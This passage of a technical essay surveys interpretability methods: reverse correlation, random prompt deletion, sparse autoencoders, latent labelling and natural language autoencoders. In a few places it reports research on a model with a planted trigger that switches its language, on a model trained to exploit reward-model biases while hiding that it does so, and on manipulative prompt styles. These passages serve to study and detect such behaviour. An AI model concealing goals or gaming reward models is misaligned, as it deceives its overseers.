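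Each gradient supplies *d* numbers, one for each input value, while each query supplies only one. If a classifier's score is linear in the 150,528 values of a colour image, a single gradient gives the template exactly and takes about as much compute as two or three ordinary runs. Averaging noise weighted by the score would take about 640,000 queries to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the template, and regression would take 150,528 to recover it exactly. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so the investigator has to average many of them, but gradients still have the advantage. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy. The bound grows with ln *d* for gradients and with *d* ln *d* for queries. In the paper's experiments,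 both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and gradients still converged faster.

Noise is therefore most useful when gradients are unavailable or uninformative. A classifier that returns only a label has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the image rarely changes the label. With noise, we can still measure how the share of "yes" answers would change if the base image shifted. Noise also works when part of the system, such as a search tool or a step that samples words at random, has no gradient.

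Averaging gradients doesn't solve the problem of responses that cancel. If a unit computes (*u·x*)², its gradient is 2(*u·x*)*u*, which points along *u* for half of all noise patterns and along −*u* for the other half, so the average is zero. But a single gradient gives *u* up to its sign. When there are several filters, multiplying each gradient by its transpose before averaging recovers the subspace they span, as it does for local templates.

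### Three methods that use the same calculation

SmoothGrad, a common way of explaining one prediction, adds noise to an image many times and averages the gradients. A plain gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, and averaging reduces these fluctuations. LIME explains a prediction without gradients. It perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, often a linear one, giving more weight to perturbed inputs close to the original.

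Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME have the same expected result when they use the same Gaussian noise. That result is

Σ⁻¹ cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))

where *a* is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance of the noise. This is the noise average with the correction for correlated noise given earlier. The simplified LIME leaves out the distance weights and any penalty for complexity, and it keeps the inputs continuous, whereas LIME's default software divides them into bins. Standard LIME can therefore give a different answer.

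Evolution strategies use the estimate to improve an input, or the settings of a program, without gradients. They try random variations around the current point, average the variations weighted by their scores, move in that direction and repeat. The essay *Reverse correlation* derives this update and points out that it is the response-triggered average from neurophysiology. A reverse-correlation experiment around a photograph would find a direction in the same way as the first step of this search, but the investigator would examine the direction instead of moving along it.

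The same essay suggests using every noise pattern twice, once as *n* and once as −*n*. Subtracting the two responses removes any constant part and anything that depends only on the strength of the pattern, both of which would otherwise add chance error. It also warns that the size, shape and centre of the noise are arbitrary, and that a nonlinear system will give different templates for different choices. Very small noise isn't necessarily best, because Agarwal and colleagues' bound on how much the explanations of two nearby inputs can differ doubles when *σ* is halved.

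### Searching for one extreme input

Activation maximisation looks for the input that produces the strongest response, usually by following the gradient uphill from a random start. For a linear unit and inputs of a fixed length, that input is the template itself, so the method gives the same result as reverse correlation, but the two methods can give completely different results for a nonlinear unit.

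Suppose that a unit responds to a 784-pixel image with

*a·x* + 3 max(0, *b·x* − 5)

where *a* is a patch of fur and *b* is a source tag, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. In white noise, *b·x* exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million images, so the noise average shows only the fur. Activation maximisation over images as long as a typical noise pattern (a length of 28) finds one with a cosine of 0.95 to the tag and 0.32 to the fur. If many real photographs contain a strong tag, this result is the more useful one. If none do, the picture is dominated by something that never affects the unit in practice.

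The search doesn't require gradients. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, used an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its noise during the search. They kept all images at the same overall contrast because the search might otherwise just raise the contrast. They allowed 100 evaluations per input dimension, or 78,400 for a 784-pixel image. By comparison, estimating a linear template with a cosine of 0.9 takes about 3,300 scores. The search can stop at a local peak, so they ran it from more than one starting point.

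The resulting pictures can be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built network circuits that made these pictures show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the network's behaviour on natural images, which a dishonest developer could do too. They also found that unmodified networks process such pictures very differently from natural images. They proved that the method can reliably explain only an extremely small set of functions, which excludes general black-box networks.

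An extreme input can still be useful for detection. Some vision-language models produce a few enormous activations, or spikes, in particular hidden channels. *Mind the Spike* (2026) used gradient ascent to find the direction that drives such a channel most strongly, then compared it with the tokens (pieces of the input) that set off the spikes. The median cosine ranged from 0.08 to 0.62 across models, so in some models the real triggers were very unlike the optimal direction. But in most models, 99% of the other tokens had a cosine below 0.05. The real trigger had the highest cosine of any token on at least 75% of spiking images in every model but one, where the figure was 44%.

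Reverse correlation with white noise also uses unnatural images, so we can't assume it is safer in general. Its advantage is that its result is clearly defined as the average influence of each pixel over a known set of stimuli. The maximiser describes only one point, which may be far from the network's normal inputs.

### Taking a hidden unit as the response

A hidden unit's activation can serve as the response, so the investigator doesn't have to name an output category. To study a direction *v* in a layer's activation space instead, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, the investigator records *v·h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) is the list of the layer's activations for stimulus *x*. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

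Estimating what a unit in an early layer of a convolutional network responds to takes little data, because the unit sees only a small patch of the image. A unit that sees 5 by 5 grey pixels has 25 weights. If its response is linear, about 110 independent noise patches give an estimate whose cosine with the true weights is 0.9. The network applies the same filter at 576 positions in a 28 by 28 image, so a few noise images provide enough patches, although neighbouring patches overlap.

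In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin fed a million noise patterns to each of their digit and photograph networks and averaged them for units in several layers. Many of the averages looked like edges at various angles. Borji and Lin report that the filters recovered from noise exactly matched the weights the networks had learned.

The gradient identity predicts this result for the first layer. A first-layer unit typically outputs max(0, *w·x* + *b*), the ReLU function. Its gradient is *w* when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so its average gradient is *w* multiplied by the share of stimuli that activate it. The match with the weights is a good test of the method, but it doesn't reveal anything new, because anyone with the network can read first-layer weights directly. For deeper units, the average is more informative and harder to check, because their weights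 apply to other units' outputs and not to pixels.

A ReLU unit that never becomes active in noise has no average. Borji and Lin had this problem with the photograph network and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth alternative, tanh, but that changes the network under study. Recording the value of *w·x* + *b* before the ReLU would avoid the problem without changing the network.

Averaging the real inputs that activate a unit most, instead of noise inputs, can misrepresent the unit's filter. *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (2017) tested this method on a model of hearing whose true filters were known. The averages differed strongly from the filters, because correlations in natural sounds distort an average just as correlated noise does.

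### Random designs for text

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an investigator can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence. They can instead randomise other things and use a regression in place of the noise average.

| What varies at random | Predictors in the regression | Meaning of a coefficient |
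|---|---|---|
| Which phrases stay in the prompt | 1 for each phrase kept, 0 for each phrase deleted | Average change in the response when the phrase is present |
| Which word fills a slot | 1 for the word used, 0 for the others | Average change compared with a reference word |
| Attributes such as tone or politeness | 1 for each attribute present, plus products of attributes | Average effect of an attribute, and how far it depends on the others |
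| Noise added to embeddings or activations | The noise values | Average slope of the response along each coordinate |

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used random deletion to find which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement. It kept each sentence with probability one half, computed the probability that the model would still make the statement, and regressed the log-odds on which sentences were kept, using the sparsity penalty described earlier. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 shortened documents were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. Ordinary regression would have needed at least 99 shortened documents.

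These coefficients show what caused the statement, whether or not it is true. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence should get a high coefficient.

When every phrase has an even chance of being kept, each coefficient in the simple regression estimates a phrase's Banzhaf value, which is the average effect of adding that phrase across every possible selection of the others. With only a few parts, an investigator can compute this value exactly by trying every selection. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) did this to measure how much an irrelevant number in a prompt influenced a model's numerical estimates.

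Deleting one part at a time is simpler than deleting parts at random. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divided prompts into three parts, removed each in turn, and counted how often the model's answer changed. This approach misses redundant information. If either of two sentences is enough for a "yes", removing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Under random deletion, each sentence would get a coefficient of 0.5, because the answer is always "yes" when it is present and "yes" half the time when it is absent.

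Factorial designs vary attributes of a prompt instead of its parts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combined two settings of the system instructions with four manipulative styles, such as personal derogation, each present or absent, to give 32 versions of the prompt for the same set of questions. Comparing the versions shows the average effect of each style on factual accuracy, deference and length. Because the experimenters chose the styles, this design can't reveal influences they didn't include.

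### A prompt with twelve removable phrases

Suppose a company asks a model whether to pay an invoice, and the prompt contains 12 phrases that could be removed. One is "the goods arrived undamaged". Two others are "in euros", which appears after the price on the order and again after the price on the invoice. Both prices are the same number, and a price without "in euros" is in dollars, so the currencies match if both phrases are present or both are absent.

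The investigator creates 400 prompts, keeping each phrase with probability one half, and records whether the model answers "yes" or "no". The model answers "yes" to 140 of the 200 prompts that include "the goods arrived undamaged" and to 60 of the 200 that omit it. The phrase's estimated effect is 140/200 − 60/200 = 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.05.

The currency phrases produce these shares of "yes" answers:

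| | Invoice "in euros" | Invoice phrase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Order "in euros" | 70% | 30% |
| Order phrase removed | 30% | 70% |

If the four combinations are equally common, the answer is "yes" half the time whether or not the order phrase is present, so the coefficient of that phrase is zero. The same is true of the invoice phrase. An investigator who looked only at single phrases would conclude that currency doesn't matter, although whether the currencies match affects the answer as much as the condition of the goods does.

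Adding a product term fixes this. The investigator codes each phrase as *z* = +1 if present and −1 if absent, and includes *z*₂*z*₃ in the regression. Its coefficient is 0.20, so the share of "yes" answers is 20 percentage points above average when the currencies match and 20 below when they don't. Twelve phrases have only 66 pairs, so the investigator can test them all. Removing one phrase at a time from the full prompt would also have exposed the problem, because removing either "in euros" creates a mismatch. This check is worthwhile because it takes only 12 extra prompts, plus repeats if the answers vary.

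Real language has interactions like this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", and miss that the praise depends on the combination. A prompt with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, too many to include without a shortcut. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which parts to delete, which lets it find the few combinations that matter without listing them all. It still needs about 20,000 queries to find combinations of up to five parts in a prompt of 100.

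A later method cuts this about tenfold. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that dropping one part from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time, on average. Their method uses decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns. It predicted the model's responses to new deletions roughly 15 to 25% better than a regression on single parts, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. The invoice example is an exception, since neither currency phrase has an effect on its own.

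A model can also get the effect of each attribute right and still make the wrong decisions. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compared language models with people who had chosen between profiles that differed in several attributes, such as skill and country of origin. The models matched people's preferences fairly well on each attribute alone, but didn't consistently match how people combined attributes or their individual choices.

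### What random text cannot reach

Random deletion can only test what is already in the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose developers planted a hidden trigger during training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random nine-token string would match the trigger about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts.

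If the investigator already has a prompt that causes the switch, deleting words becomes practical. If the model needs all three words, each would get a coefficient of 0.25, because the switch happens in a quarter of the prompts that contain that word and in none of the others. The case also shows why avoiding a list of concepts is useful. In many of the middle and later layers, probes for French classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal was present and disrupting it stopped the switch.

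Searches of the web, PubMed and a preprint server found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied reverse correlation by name to a language model. The closest was *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which drew 100 common adjectives at random, put different subsets into prompts for five models and measured the effect on performance. A small number of adjectives had a disproportionate influence. The study used Shapley values, which resemble Banzhaf values but give equal total weight to each subset size. Banzhaf values give each word an even chance of being included, so with 100 words about 96% of subsets would contain between 40 and 60. They are therefore a poor measure of a word's effect when it is used alone or with a few others.

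Slightly earlier, *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) used the same kind of adaptive sampling chain with language models that Peterson and colleagues had used with people.

### Noise in embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, to which Gaussian noise can be added. The regression gives one coefficient per number, so it describes a direction, not the importance of a word. The dot product of the coefficients with the embedding of "dog" minus the embedding of "cat" predicts the effect of replacing "cat" with "dog". This assumes that the response is roughly linear between the two embeddings, so it is best to check the prediction by making the replacement.

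This approach requires access to the model's internals, so gradients are usually available too, and they take less computation. For one position in a layer with 4,096 activations, a yes/no experiment would need about 27,000 trials to reach a cosine of 0.9. Noise makes more sense when the response is generated text that someone has to judge, because such a response has no usable gradient.

Choosing the strength of the noise is difficult because the usable range is narrow and differs greatly between models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models by adding noise to the activations for one of two sentences. For each model, they found a lower limit, below which it identified the noisy sentence no better than chance, and an upper limit, above which it began to fail very easy comprehension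 questions. The upper limit was only about two to four times the lower one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would be too weak for Qwen3-32B to detect, since its range was 0.10 to 0.22, but more than ten times the upper limit for Mistral-Small-24B.

The lower limit depends on a forced choice between two answers, and the model's log-odds may change under weaker noise. The upper limit is more of a concern, because beyond it the experiment measures how a damaged model behaves. A larger model doesn't necessarily tolerate more noise. *Readout Representation* (2025) measured how far the activations of GPT-2 and OPT models could move before the original text was no longer recoverable, and found no systematic relation between that distance and the number of activations per layer, though vision models did show one.

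Most of the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could also report that noise was present. A model's answer might therefore change merely because it detects a disturbance. If detection depends only on the strength of the noise, *n* and −*n* change the answer in the same way, so this effect cancels in the average. It still adds random error, which pairing each noise pattern with its negative would remove.

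Corrupted text has similar limits. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared randomly deleting words with randomly replacing characters. At the same rate, replacing characters disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much, because one wrong letter can split a word into several unrelated pieces. In nine sentence-embedding models, deleting 10% of words left about 86% of the original score on a similarity task, while replacing 10% of characters left 42% to 57%. At a rate of 50%, deleting words left about 47% and replacing characters left 1% to 6%.

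Replacing characters at high rates is a poor choice for reverse correlation because little of the original behaviour remains to explain. The results also depend partly on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The models' curves nearly coincided when words were missing but spread apart when characters were replaced.

Deleting half the words can also leave too little meaning, even if deleting half the sentences in a long document works well. Keeping each word with probability 0.9 leaves the text closer to normal, but each word is then rarely absent, so estimating its effect with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many prompts. A short pilot can help set the deletion rate. A rate is useful if the model still answers simple control questions about the shortened text correctly and its answer to the main question sometimes changes.

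## Learning a dictionary of features from activations

Dictionary learning needs only a large sample of activations, whereas reverse correlation needs a response to explain, even if it is only the activation of one hidden unit. Dictionary learning searches for a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature.

A common explanation for why single units respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions.

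### More features than dimensions

The smallest example stores two features in one number. Suppose a unit's activation is *h* = *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the non-negative strengths of two features. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the two coincide in one input in 10,000. On all other inputs, max(0, *h*) equals *a* and max(0, −*h*) equals *b*, so a later layer can read both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this kind of decoder approaches perfect recovery as the features get rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

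In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, like *a* and *b* above. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

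Large layers have room for far more features. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. In a layer with 4,096 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so reading one feature picks up very little of another.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks. A unit can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features produce such units whenever their directions are rotated away from the units' axes, even if there are no more features than dimensions. With either superposition or rotation, an investigator has to look at directions other than the units' axes. Superposition also requires a dictionary with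 more directions than dimensions, which rules out principal component analysis.

### From image patches to language models

Dictionary learning predates the networks to which researchers now apply it. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an unsupervised algorithm to encode natural images with only a few elements active at a time. The learned elements were small, oriented patterns, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, although the algorithm had not been designed to look for edges. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, extended the analysis to codes with more elements than input dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, so many combinations can describe the same image, and sparsity helps to choose among them.

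In 2023, two groups applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found latents for things like Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. In 2024, researchers applied the method to much larger models. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the OpenAI autoencoder.

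### Training a sparse autoencoder

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model under study.
2. Run the model on a large and varied set of inputs, and record the layer's activations.
3. Train an encoder, which turns each activation vector into a list of latent values that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list.
4. For each latent, collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

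Human concepts enter only at the fourth step. In the older version of the method, the encoder and decoder compute

*z* = max(0, *W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

where *h* is the activation vector, *z* is the list of latent values and *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector. Each row of *W* is the pattern that one latent looks for. Each column of *D* is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The vector *b* is a learned baseline, and *c* raises or lowers the threshold of each latent. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

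‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by *λ*. The investigator wants to limit the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the sum instead. The columns of *D* must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every column.

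The substitute has a side effect. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 has strength *a*, its latent value *z* minimises (*a* − *z*)² + *λz*, which gives *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. The penalty therefore makes every feature look weaker than it is. The top-k version avoids this by keeping the *k* largest latent values and setting the others to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

The loss is then just ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the investigator sets the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues found that this version reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity. Work such as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to avoid the shrinkage.

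Some latents "die" during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's autoencoder were still active at the end of training. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

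### Three colours in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions, which is also enough to follow an autoencoder by hand. Let the directions be

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions for red, green and blue all have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The first of the layer's two units rises with red and falls with both green and blue, so it has no single meaning. Suppose training has found these directions, the encoder and decoder both use them, and *b* and *c* are zero.

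An input with red at strength 2 gives the activation vector (2, 0). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 2 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue. The two negative numbers are interference, and max(0, ·) sets them to zero, giving the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the reconstruction is exact.

With an L1 penalty of *λ* = 0.4, this code would have a loss of 0.8, all of it from the penalty. Lowering the red latent to 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76, so training would settle there. The top-k version with *k* = 1 keeps the value at 2.

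Adding green at strength 1 changes the activation vector to (1.5, 0.87). The encoder gets 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue, so the decoder returns (1.5, 0), with green missing. A search for the best code with two active colours would find red 2 and green 1, so the information isn't lost. But a single-pass encoder can't do this for every pair of colours, whatever its weights. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap in general. When *k* features are active together, the number of dimensions needed grows almost as fast as *k*² for a fixed linear readout, but only roughly as *k* times a logarithm for a sparse search. Single-pass encoders remain popular because running a search for every activation would be slow.

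Training also has to find the directions. If the colours mostly occur alone, the activation vectors mostly lie along three rays, and a dictionary with one direction per ray gives the lowest loss. Principal component analysis would return two perpendicular axes that mix the colours.

### Size, sparsity, layer and data

A larger dictionary can include rarer features. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders with more latents generally did better on measures such as the recovery of known features, and that larger language models needed larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. Ten times as many latents took about four times as many tokens to finish training, and the run on GPT-4's activations used 40 billion tokens. Low reconstruction error isn't enough, however. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an autoencoder could achieve it by storing a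 separate direction for every activation, which would reveal nothing about what the model represents.

Even a huge dictionary favours common, strong features. If a feature occurs in a fraction *f* of tokens with strength *a*, giving it a latent lowers the average error by at most *fa*², regardless of how much the feature affects the model's output. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the GPT-4 run. Gao and colleagues also count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, so they would usually count a latent for such a feature as dead even if it worked. This seriously limits the method's use for finding planted triggers or rare failures.

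Letting more latents be active on each input makes the reconstructed activations more accurate, but Gao and colleagues found that it also made the latents harder to describe by simple patterns of tokens. When the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions in the activations, many latents were active on a large share of inputs and most of the quality measures got worse.

The choice of layer determines which stage of processing the dictionary describes. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The autoencoder's training data matter just as much. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the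 biases from synthetic documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Automated investigators found the cause of the behaviour using an autoencoder whose training data included these documents, but an autoencoder trained without them did not learn a clear latent for it.

Investigators can also change what the dictionary is trained to reconstruct. A transcoder predicts the output of a later part of the network from an earlier layer's activations, so its latents describe steps of a computation. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, or for two models at once, and a latent that is active in only one model may point to a difference between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes another variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, for whole turns of a conversation.

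Researchers can measure how much a dictionary leaves out, which they can't do with a list of concepts. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a dictionary on GPT-2's activations for sentences about two named people. The fifteen latents most selective for particular names explained 31% of the variance in the activations, and the whole dictionary explained 99.7%. But high scores like this can make a dictionary look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, the model scored 98.2% on a common scale where deleting the activations scores zero, but it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

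### What dictionaries have turned up

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher couldn't have named the concept that answers their question beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. They accept that simpler methods do better at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance.

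In their main example, Movva and colleagues started with news headlines and a record of how much engagement each one received. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this get more engagement". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models or skipping the autoencoder, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

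A hypothesis of this kind is easy to test, because people or a language model can mark which headlines contain the concept without using the latent. The test should use new headlines, since a search through thousands of latents will find some that predict engagement by chance. Because the test applies to the description and not the latent, the hypothesis may fail if the latent tracks something narrower than its description, and the investigator may then discard a real feature.

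Other researchers compared latents for the outputs of two OLMo2 models in the same way and found that the larger model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In data on which chatbot answers people preferred, latents showed that people often chose toxic answers and often rejected answers emphasising environmental sustainability. Autoencoders trained on protein models have also suggested which patterns of amino acids make a protein stable when heated.

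Using a relative of the transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned a rhyme in advance, which is the best-tested discovery about a model's own workings. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, a latent for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The second line ended in "rabbit", and experiments that changed the activations confirmed the planning. For the sum 36 + 59, they found one latent for the approximate sizes of the numbers and another for the last digit of the answer, and few people would have thought to design a probe for either.

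All these discoveries have ordinary names, partly because the people who reported them had to describe them in words. So we can't infer from the list how many latents have no good description.

### Attaching labels afterwards

A dictionary with millions of latents is too large for people to read, so language models write most of the labels. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trained an autoencoder without labels on the image-and-text model CLIP, then automatically named the resulting concepts.

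To label a language model's latent, investigators usually give an "explainer" model five to twenty of the texts that activate the latent most, with the activating words marked, and ask what the texts share. A second model, the evaluator, then scores the label. In a detection test, it reads a mixture of activating and random texts and decides which ones fit the label. In a generation test, it writes new texts to fit the label, and investigators check whether they activate the latent. In a third kind of test, investigators increase or remove the latent's activation and check whether the original model's output changes as the label suggests.

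A label that is too broad can easily pass a detection test. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still received a high score. They found that such errors get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

The same weakness can hide a feature that nobody has a word for. Suppose a latent in an image classifier responds to the source tag in a horse picture. The explainer sees twenty pictures of horses, each with small lettering near the edge, and labels the latent "horse". If 3% of random photographs show horses, the label fits all the activating pictures and only 3% of the random ones, so its balanced accuracy is 98.5%. But if only a fifth of horse pictures have the tag, the latent doesn't activate on the other four-fifths. An investigator searching the dictionary for anything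 strange would pass over this latent because it is labeled "horse" and has an excellent score.

A generation test would probably expose this label, since most new pictures of horses would leave the latent inactive. But labels that are too narrow tend to score well on a generation test, so an investigator needs both kinds of test. Neither kind helps with weak activations missing from the explainer's examples. An investigator would therefore do well to read examples from the whole range of a latent's activation, and to look for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

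Labels also depend on which examples the explainer is given. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeatedly generated labels for the same latent from different samples of its activating texts. One common method gave identical wording 12.2% of the time and another never did. Their alternative replaces free prose with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. These parts can follow one another or apply only in a given context, so "a political title, then a last name" becomes one field followed by another.

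Semantic regexes gave identical labels 33.6% of the time and were about as accurate as prose. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the prose methods. In a user study, 24 AI experts predicted what would activate a latent at least as well with semantic regexes as with prose for 9 of 12 latents. However, Boggust and colleagues had chosen latents that both kinds of description captured accurately, so the study provides little evidence about latents that are hard to name.

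The formal language makes some failures easier to see. When a latent has no common theme, the explainer tends to produce a long string of unrelated alternatives, which is a better warning than a fluent sentence. But a field must still name a familiar category. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to famous musicians' names but was labeled with just the field "musician", which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it strongly.

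### Descriptions in place of latents

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text instead of using a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. The loss is again the squared reconstruction error, with the text taking the place of the latents. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the original texts, because the verbaliser produced nonsense without this step.

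The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and their descriptions led to at least one discovery that would have been hard to plan. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before any plausible hint of it, such as the word "vodka", appeared in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

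Automated investigators were also given the model with the hidden habit of exploiting reward models. With a natural language autoencoder, they could identify the cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the synthetic documents. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

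The main danger is that the descriptions contain made-up claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, based on claims that could be checked against the text. About 64% of claims about the text's theme were correct, compared with only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words.

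Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, by starting training with false summaries written by Claude. In the resulting system, 99.3% of claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a system that started from honest summaries. Even with honest summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Reconstruction may still succeed because false statements can work as a code. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing" for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn what that phrase stood for. Another possible reason is that a few true words provide most of the useful information, since both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly.

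Editing a description and observing the effect on the model is a better check. For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then shifted the model's activations along the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

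A sparse autoencoder's latent can represent a real feature even if its label is wrong, and an investigator can identify it by number until they find a better label. A natural language autoencoder outputs only text, so it must either paraphrase a feature that has no name or leave it out.

### Subspaces instead of single directions

Some features take one of several values. The day of the week, for example, has seven possible values, and a dictionary might represent them with seven latents without indicating that they are related. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for the whole group at once. They expect a network to represent mutually exclusive values in a shared subspace, because such values never interfere with each other, and to keep the subspaces of separate groups perpendicular.

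Suppose that every object has one of the three colours above and one of two shapes, and that a third dimension, perpendicular to the colour plane, stores the shape. Seen only in the colour plane, the activations lie along three rays, and each has close neighbours. A wrong division, which puts shape together with part of colour, scatters the points over a whole plane and moves them further apart. Huang and Hahn's method uses this difference:

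1. Rotate the activation space and divide its coordinates into blocks.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbour within each block.
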